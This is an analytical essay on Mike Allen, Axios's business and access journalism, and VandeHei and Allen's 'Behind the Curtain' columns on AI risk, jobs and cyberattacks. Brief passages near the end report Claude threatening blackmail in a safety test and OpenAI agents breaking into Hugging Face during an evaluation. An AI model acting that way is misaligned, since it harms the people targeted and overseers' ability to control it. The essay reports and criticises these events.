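Allen and VandeHei chose the lead story between 4:15 and 5:00 each morning. BuzzFeed News found that it was almost always some sort of scoop, though on 9 January 2018 it drew mainly on reports by the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post. Allen gathered material by talking to people all day. Jason Miller, a former Trump campaign adviser, said their calls could last half an hour or more and that Allen called this his "getting smart" time. Swan met sources over drinks and dinner in the evenings. Allen and Swan covered the White House with occasional help, while the Times, the Post and Politico each had a handful of reporters there.

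Allen then wrote Axios AM seven days a week. In 2026 he shares the work with colleagues and credits them by name. In *Surviving chaos*, Allen (2026) thanked Noah Bressner for "orchestrating" the edition of 23 November, which seems to mean assembling it, and named Bill Kole as its editor. Shane Savitsky orchestrated Allen's *Jeffries' Day 1 plans* (2026) in August, which Carolyn DiPaolo and Andrew Pantazi edited. He also orchestrated Allen's *AI's black box* (2026) in early September. Avery Lotz orchestrated Allen's *Inside the dinner* (2026). Erica Pandey was the "weekend host" of *It's not too late* (2026) on Saturday 12 September, and Katie Lewis edited it.

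These editions open with a word count and a reading time, which were not yet included in January 2019 (Axios, 2019). The 23 November edition was 1,468 words, or 5½ minutes. The five range from 1,378 to 1,861 words, and their stated times all work out to about 270 words a minute.

On 23 November, two news items and a notice of Allen's interview with Bob Woodward came before "1 big thing". That lead item was management advice adapted from VandeHei's newsletter for chief executives, with eight bullet points on running a company amid chaos. It ended by inviting senior executives to request access to the newsletter. The news that Democrats had clinched the biggest House majority for either party since the early 1990s came second. An editor choosing purely by importance would probably not have put the advice first.

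### Advertising and the sale to Cox

In early 2018 an advertiser paid about $75,000 to sponsor Axios AM for a week, a source told BuzzFeed News. That was a quarter more than the top price for Playbook in Allen's last year there. Axios had 260,000 subscribers across 11 newsletters and said readers opened about half of the emails. The company took in more than $12 million in 2017. If every week sold at $75,000, Axios AM would earn $3.9 million a year, about a third of that revenue.

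Schwartz sold companies including Boeing and Koch Industries short advertisements that looked much like Axios items. Launch deals with BP, Walmart and others started in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, he told Columbia Journalism Review. "Smart brevity works in editorial," he told BuzzFeed News. "And so therefore it works in advertising." VandeHei called the ads *native advertising*, which Allen had been accused of in 2013.

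Subscriptions took much longer. VandeHei had talked of charging $10,000 or more, and in January 2017 he told Wang that he would consider the first year a success if Axios had launched a subscription business by the end of it. Axios did not launch Axios Pro, a service for investors and policy professionals, until 2022. By then investors had put in $55 million, and the company had become better known through "Axios," a documentary series that HBO began showing in 2018. The series won an Emmy for Swan's interview with Trump. In September 2022 the three founders published *Smart Brevity*, a book that teaches the style to people who write at work.

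A month before the book came out, they agreed to sell Axios to Cox Enterprises, a family-owned Atlanta business that had started in newspapers and was already an investor. Reporting on its own sale, Axios (2022) said the deal valued the company at $525 million and attributed the figure to "sources familiar with the deal". Michigan Public (2022) noted that the price was more than five times the $100 million in revenue that Axios reportedly expected that year. Cox promised a further $25 million for expansion and took four of the seven board seats. The founders took the other three and kept control of editorial direction and daily operations.

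Cox would own 70% of Axios, and the founders and employees would keep about 30%, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Axios HQ's *Axios, valued at $525 million, to be sold to Cox Enterprises*. At the $525 million sale price, 30% was worth about $157 million. CNN (2022) reported that Cox said the founders would hold "substantial stakes", and The Hill's *Axios sold to Cox Enterprises for $525 million* described each founder as a minority shareholder. Allen's share of the 30% is not public.

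The sale left out Axios HQ, which makes software that helps companies write emails in a style similar to Axios's. It had more than 300 clients and about $6 million in annual recurring revenue. It became a separate company under Schwartz, with the three founders as majority owners and Cox as a minority owner, according to Benton Institute's *Cox Enterprises scoops up Axios for $525 million*.

Axios laid off about 50 people, a tenth of its staff, in August 2024. It has since recovered, and by September 2026 it had reached its revenue goal for the year. Peterson (2026), in *Axios preps new Axios Direct feeds for AI models, agents*, could learn only that revenue had grown by between 10% and 50%. Axios planned to sell Axios Direct, a new set of news feeds for AI systems, to investment companies first. VandeHei (2026), in *Axios ahead*, also announced newsletters for particular job titles, starting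 with chief executives, and more live events.

Some of Axios's money now comes from OpenAI, which Allen's newsletter covers regularly. Under a three-year deal, OpenAI is paying to start 13 local newsletters, and Axios lets OpenAI train its models on Axios's free articles, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios wants to save local news with AI*.

### Access in the first Trump term

In Axios's first week, Columbia Journalism Review questioned whether its access to Trump's aides was worth much, since the aides constantly contradicted one another. Allen answered that the confusion was an opportunity because people didn't know what to trust, but he admitted that sometimes the mixed messages couldn't be sorted out.

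A year later, White House reporters were joking that "Axios" was Greek for "access". Allen told BuzzFeed News, "It's Greek for worthy, dude." The complaint behind the joke was partly about length. A long newspaper story has room to test an official's claim, but an item of a few bullet points may contain little besides the claim. Political operatives and officials who offered Allen exclusives said his style made talking points easier to circulate. The drawback for them was that readers could sometimes guess the source too easily.

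On 24 January 2017, for instance, Axios (2017) printed a text message that an unnamed senior White House aide had sent Allen at bedtime: "Back on track. Upper hand. Offense and action." The message is a slogan, and the aide's anonymity adds nothing to it. But Allen reported in the same item that on the fourth day of the administration, a top official was already discussing who might replace Sean Spicer, the press secretary.

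Jon Lovett, a former speechwriter for President Obama, raised a different objection when VandeHei appeared on his podcast, *Pod Save America*. Swan had been the first to report that Trump would withdraw from the Paris climate agreement. By Lovett's account, Swan explained why the withdrawal mattered by calling it a win for Trump and a defeat for Democrats. Lovett said it mattered because of its effect on the planet. He asked whether Axios was assuming that smart readers already knew the consequences, or that the consequences weren't important enough to mention.

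VandeHei replied that one could write 20 versions of any "Be smart" and that Axios would not always choose well. He asked critics to judge the coverage as a whole and said that people who came away better informed would keep reading. This is a fair defence of a single item. Axios employed an energy reporter, Amy Harder, and may well have covered the climate effects elsewhere. But Lovett suspected a habit, and VandeHei could have answered that only by showing that other items dealt with consequences. Reader loyalty doesn't settle the question either, because readers can't easily notice what an item left out.

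The Paris story also shows why Axios was hard to dismiss. A rival reporter called the administration and found that senior officials who should have known about the decision didn't, and the reporter doubted they were spinning. Swan's scoop was accurate and early, though Lovett could still be right that it was narrow.

Allen's sourcing of remarks by Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, is harder to defend. In January 2018 Bannon was under attack for having talked to Michael Wolff, author of *Fire and Fury*, a book about chaos in the White House. Allen wrote that Bannon would not comment on the record. He then quoted a text from "a source with knowledge of this matter", and put that description in quotation marks. The source said more than a dozen staff members or colleagues of the president had talked to Wolff because the White House was cooperating with the book. BuzzFeed News took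 the quotation marks as a hint that the source was Bannon himself.

When asked about the wording, Allen called it "a salute to the intelligence of our readers" and said that they understood it. Some surely did, and the anonymity hid nothing from them. But a reader who missed the hint would have mistaken a man's defence of himself for independent support. The label "senior administration official" had worked in much the same way on the flight to Baghdad.

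VandeHei's general answer was that it is "dumb" to call access bad without asking what reporters do with it. Axios published good evidence for both sides on 7 January 2018. Axios (2018) led that morning with an exclusive apology from Bannon, who wanted it published. Swan had got it by asking Bannon whether he wanted to apologise through Axios. In Swan's weekly newsletter that day, Axios (2018) used copies of Trump's private schedule to reveal that the president often started work at about 11 a.m., after hours of "Executive Time" spent mostly on television and Twitter. The White House had been releasing sanitised schedules. Allen had also published a text in which Spicer threatened to report him to the authorities for harassment.

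These stories rebut the charge that Axios protected its sources, at least in its bigger scoops, but not the complaint about how it presented routine items. Allen told BuzzFeed News that he wanted to cut the noise and have the people who knew Trump best explain how he made decisions. But those people were also fighting one another for influence, and a few bullet points rarely leave room to say so.

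In February 2025, early in Trump's second term, VandeHei (2025) told critics in *Axios Finish Line* that Axios had no opinion section, asked its staff not to share their political leanings publicly, and would cover every topic "clinically and unemotionally, like a doctor". The policy may well reduce open partisanship, but it doesn't answer Lovett's criticism, because whoever writes "Why it matters" above a story about a climate agreement still has to decide whether to mention the climate.

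## AI in the "Behind the Curtain" columns

VandeHei and Allen wrote "Behind the Curtain" together at Politico years before they brought the name to Axios. Adweek's *'Top Journalist' Mike Allen Guesses His Role In Leibovich Book* covered one of these columns, in which they guessed that Mark Leibovich's forthcoming book, *This Town*, would give Allen at least a chapter. The book came out in July 2013, so the joint column is at least that old.

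By early November 2023, VandeHei and Allen were writing about AI at Axios, in a column called *What AI architects fear most (in 2024)*. In many later columns, too, they ask people who build or regulate AI what worries them and report the answers, often without naming the sources, in Axios's usual short, labelled items. Playbook had reported the private thinking of White House aides in much the same way.

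*AI's doom or boom*, a February 2024 column by VandeHei and Allen, mostly collected public statements. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had put the chance that AI could destroy humanity at between 10% and 25%. The investor Marc Andreessen expected something close to utopia. Both camps thought AI was immensely powerful, and VandeHei and Allen thought they were probably right. But the columnists included a warning from Scott Rosenberg, Axios's managing editor for technology, that this belief was also self-serving because it made the believers' own work seem all-important. By November 2026, VandeHei and Allen were giving readers nearly the opposite advice.

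VandeHei and Allen weren't always gloomy in between. In *Your personal Ph.D. army* (September 2024), they looked forward to everyone having a team of virtual experts.

### The jobs forecast

In May 2025 Amodei told VandeHei and Allen that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The American rate was then just above 4%. VandeHei and Allen published the interview on 28 May as *A white-collar bloodbath*. They wrote that other leading AI executives had privately told them the same concern, and that Amodei had agreed to go on the record.

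Allen and VandeHei wrote that they had talked to scores of chief executives, and that every one was "working furiously" on how and when AI could displace workers at scale. They predicted that companies "will shift from humans to machines" once the technology could match a human, perhaps in six months or perhaps in several years. This is a stronger claim than Amodei's, which was about what AI could do to entry-level jobs. A chief executive who is studying how to replace people may still find that it doesn't pay. The column also listed recent job cuts at Microsoft, Walmart and CrowdStrike, but quoted only CrowdStrike as linking its cuts to AI.

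Axios was part of the trend. Allen and Jim VandeHei disclosed that its managers had to explain why AI wouldn't be doing a job before getting approval to fill it. They added that humans always wrote and edited Axios stories.

Amodei also floated a "token tax", named after the small chunks of text in which AI companies measure use. The government would take perhaps 3% of the revenue a company earned each time someone used its model, and redistribute the money. He pointed out that this was not in his economic interest. VandeHei and Allen wrote that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as he expected. At 3%, raising one trillion would take about $33 trillion of revenue, roughly what the American economy produces in a year. In April 2026 they put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $30 billion, on which the tax would raise $900 million.

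Two days after the interview, Axios's own AI newsletter reported that many economists expected a milder effect than the forecast, and that critics thought AI leaders had a vested interest in playing up the impact because they needed to raise enormous sums (Axios, 2025). Klarna, a payments company that had wanted to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", had just taken on more support staff because customers wanted the option of talking to a person. IBM had predicted in 2023 that AI would soon replace around 8,000 jobs, but two years later AI had replaced a couple of hundred.

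Amodei's five years run until May 2030, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. The evidence from 2026 points to trouble for young workers, but on a much smaller scale. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other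 than AI must explain at least part of the drop.

The American and French findings fit the first stage that the column described, in which companies stop opening new positions. None of the three studies found the mass replacement that the column said would follow. The 19% is a gap between groups of workers, not the share of jobs that have disappeared. For Amodei to be right, the damage would have to grow several times over and spread into general unemployment within three and a half years.

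### From lost jobs to extinction

In the same interview, Amodei said that people who dismiss such warnings as hype should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" On 16 June 2025, VandeHei and Allen published another column, *What if they're right?*, which applied the question to what they called the most outlandish claim about AI, that it could exceed human intelligence, escape control and threaten human existence.

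Amodei does think extinction is possible, so the authors weren't inventing a view for him. But the question "What if they're right?" had first appeared in an article about unemployment. Economists can check an unemployment forecast against hiring figures and correct it as they go, but nobody can do that with a forecast of extinction. The question is a good reason to investigate a claim, but it isn't evidence for the claim.

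The column explained *p(doom)*, a person's estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei's figure was still 10–25%, Elon Musk's was as high as 20%, and the podcaster and AI researcher Lex Fridman's was about 10%. The column asked whether readers would board a plane with those odds of crashing. The comparison makes the estimates seem more reliable than they are, because crash rates can be calculated from past flights, while p(doom) is a judgement about something that has never happened.

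People who give a p(doom) may not be estimating the same event, either. Earlier that June, in *The scariest AI reality*, VandeHei and Allen quoted Musk as seeing a 10–20% chance "that it goes bad". In *What if they're right?* this became a risk of up to 20% that AI could destroy the world. The column also gave no time frame for any of its figures. VandeHei and Allen were clearer in *The AI twilight zone* in September 2026, when they reported that Anthropic's head of alignment science (the study of how to make AI do what people intend) put the chance that AI would kill humanity in the next decade at over 10%.

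"Behind the Curtain" argued that the danger should be taken seriously, partly because Axios had counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. That is too many to dismiss as a few eccentrics, but the count means less without knowing how many of their colleagues stayed and weren't worried.

Their other reason was that the companies don't fully understand what they have built, which was the subject of *The scariest AI reality*. Programmers write the instructions that Microsoft Word follows, but a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, learns from vast amounts of text, and its makers can't explain exactly why it produces one word rather than another. Amodei had called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had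 also said publicly that his company hadn't solved the problem. Allen and VandeHei also asked ChatGPT to explain the problem and had a person at OpenAI check the answer.

The claim that AI companies don't fully understand their own technology is the best supported in any of the columns, since the companies openly admit it even though it is unflattering. But they also argue that people can control a technology without fully understanding it. The column reported that argument but didn't really answer it. The main example it included of a model misbehaving came from a safety test, in which Claude threatened to blackmail an engineer it had read about in fictional emails.

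### Pathogens and cyberattacks

By July 2026, VandeHei and Allen were routinely asking AI leaders which risk worried them most. *AI titans' biggest private fear* reported that almost all of them named a killer pathogen, which someone might create with AI's help before governments could detect or stop it. VandeHei and Allen called this plausible but not likely.

They also cited a survey of 272 researchers by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The researchers estimated a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and gave the same figure for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so the estimates cover not only engineered plagues but also cyberattacks that do that much damage without killing anyone.

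The column focused on cyberattacks that November, after a series of failures affected Microsoft's email, American air travel and Chase bank. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, published by Axios on 17 November, Walker (2026) reported that the outages probably weren't connected, though the vulnerabilities they revealed might be. The next day, in *Trust, but prepare*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) said the most likely explanation was a first wave of unintended consequences from powerful AI.

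The column's own list of causes was more mixed. According to the government, the air travel shutdown began when workers replaced old copper wires with fibre, which has nothing to do with AI. In other cases, people had broken systems while rushing to fix bugs that AI had found. Hackers were attacking weak systems, including supermarket refrigerators in Europe, and Google said it had for the first time found attackers using AI to launch attacks with no human involved. The column advised readers to reset their passwords, keep some cash at home and not panic.

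### Two columns in three days

On Sunday 22 November, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* on conversations with more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity. All expected cyberattacks to be constant and highly disruptive over the next 18 months. Allen led that day's Axios AM, *AI's 2027 reckoning* (Allen, 2026), with the column. The column's title echoed "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario about superhuman AI that VandeHei and Allen had earlier described as wholly speculative.

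Allen and Jim VandeHei wrote, "We write this neither to forecast nor frighten," but the column did contain forecasts. They passed on leaders' private predictions about the next 18 months and added some of their own, such as that many future outages would be real attacks. They kept to one subject, though, and were careful about the recent past, saying that most of the failures seemed to come from attempts to make systems safer. The few sources they named included Bridgewater, a hedge fund that was managing money on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising attack within a year. Another, Horacio Rozanski, urged precautions, but he runs Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services to the government.

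On Tuesday 24 November VandeHei and Allen published *When reality shouts*. They began by granting that people in business and power usually exaggerate. When it came to AI's ability to do irreparable damage, however, the media, the White House and Congress should "just believe them". They then asked for three things:

1. Congress should make AI its only short-term priority, probably with the president leading.
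2. The government should force AI companies to put safety and cybersecurity first. Most of the leading companies would "gladly slow down a bit" if their rivals did.
3. Leaders should talk to the public about AI's benefits and dangers nearly every day.

Sunday's column was about cyberattacks, and Tuesday's was about whether anyone could control AI at all. Allen and VandeHei had also stopped presenting themselves as messengers and become advocates, writing that President Trump's top cyber officials "privately agree with us". This is hard to reconcile with VandeHei's statement in 2025 that Axios had no opinion section. Axios's website also tags the column as not being opinion, though that may be a default setting.

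The evidence had changed much less. The authors again cited failures at airports and banks, which they had earlier attributed mostly to repairs. Failed repairs show that old software breaks easily, but they are weak evidence about whether AI companies can control their models.

They also cited "two dozen researchers inside these companies" who thought their AI too powerful and uncontrollable to release. These seem to be the sources of Madison Mills, an Axios reporter whose scoop led Axios AM that morning. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Allen (2026) said the scoop was based on conversations with more than two dozen people. The column presented them as a united group of insiders, but Mills's sources included people outside the companies, and they disagreed with one another. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely.

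### Whether to believe them

AI executives have something to gain from sounding frightened, because investors won't want to miss out on a technology so powerful that it might end civilisation. In the 2025 interview, Amodei voiced the critics' objection himself, saying, "We don't believe you. You're just hyping it up." VandeHei and Allen pointed out that he had spent that day on stage promoting what Claude could do. He acknowledged the contradiction, but said workers would be a little better off if the warning got through. His question "what if they're right?" does not settle what motivates the warnings.

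*The AI twilight zone* offers a better reply, which is that the labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so their staff may be warning about progress that outsiders can't yet see. This early access is an advantage, but it also means that outsiders can't check what the staff say.

Some of the warnings don't look like marketing, because the people giving them had little to gain. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Several of Mills's sources complained that their own executives were out of touch with the risks.

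A company's decision to hold back a product is harder to interpret. In *We've been warned*, from April 2026, VandeHei and Allen emphasized Anthropic's plan not to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding security holes, to the general public. Two months later, the company launched a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026).

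The offer to slow down also commits nobody to anything until rivals slow down first, though it was public. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) had reported in September that AI executives and researchers were urging governments and other outsiders to impose restraint.

Private agreement among AI leaders shows that they believe what they say, or at least say it consistently. It can't count as 50 separate findings, because many of these people work for the same few companies and read the same essays. Their talks with VandeHei and Allen aren't fully private either, since an executive can expect to see the remarks in Axios without a name attached. Amodei gave the two columnists his 38-page essay on AI's dangers before he published it in January 2026, and they wrote a column about it. The old dispute over access applies here too. The agreement on cyberattacks carries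 more weight, because it included people who want AI to develop faster and because outsiders can look for the attacks.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of them had joined the attack. *When reality shouts* asked for readers' belief without mentioning the attack, which was better evidence about control of AI than anyone's word.

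Axios' earlier column *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon* (2025), published on 19 January, reported talk that a top company, possibly OpenAI, was about to announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents", while warning that the AI world was full of hype. The next day Altman told people on X to cut their expectations by "100x", according to *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025). He was answering rumours that OpenAI had already built an AI with general human abilities, a claim the column hadn't made. OpenAI then released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, on 23 January, and Deep Research, which compiled reports, on 2 February. The column's sources were right that agents were about to arrive, but the talk of "a true replacement for human workers" was premature.

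Few critics have addressed the columns directly, and the sharpest comments are about this one. Meyer (2025) called it "rather breathless" in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Tangermann doubted, in *Rumors Swirl That OpenAI Is About to Reveal a “PhD-Level” Human-Tier Intelligence*, that existing models could even begin one of the column's examples, building new payment software on request.

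Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, was writing about executives, but her argument is also relevant to the columns. She thinks talk of extinction lets companies avoid answering for harm they already do, and she gives opposition to data centres as an example of what they would rather not discuss. Her criticism doesn't apply to the columns on jobs, but it partly applies to *When reality shouts*, which cites the public's loathing of data centres as a sign that leaders had explained AI badly. Someone whose power bill has gone up may understand data centres well and still object to them.

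### OpenAI's money

Tangermann also called Allen and VandeHei "hardly neutral observers". Four days before the super-agents column, Axios (2025) had announced that OpenAI would pay for Axios to expand into four cities. The deal now covers 13 local newsletters. VandeHei told Columbia Journalism Review that OpenAI was interested in the deal because "they need some wins".

Axios has a standard disclosure about its deal with OpenAI, which includes a statement that Axios keeps its editorial independence. On 30 May 2025, Axios printed it in its AI newsletter, below an item about a licensing agreement between Amazon and the New York Times. The same morning, Axios AM led with "The Great Fusing", a "Behind the Curtain" column about how the government and the AI companies had come to depend on each other. The column named OpenAI repeatedly but had no disclosure. In July 2026, Axios included the disclosure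 in *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), but not in that month's column on pathogens, which cited Altman.

At least eight of the columns published between January 2025 and September 2026 discussed OpenAI or Altman by name without mentioning OpenAI's deal with Axios. The Next Web's *OpenAI is funding 13 Axios local newsletters in a three-year deal* reports that most Axios coverage of OpenAI also leaves out the partnership unless the story is about media deals. An Axios staff member told Columbia Journalism Review anonymously that the omissions had made reporters uneasy.

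OpenAI's money probably doesn't explain the positions taken in the columns. Amodei, their most prominent named source, runs one of OpenAI's main rivals, and Allen and VandeHei want the government to force all the leading labs to accept oversight. But they have also asked readers to take AI companies at their word, so readers should know that OpenAI pays Axios.
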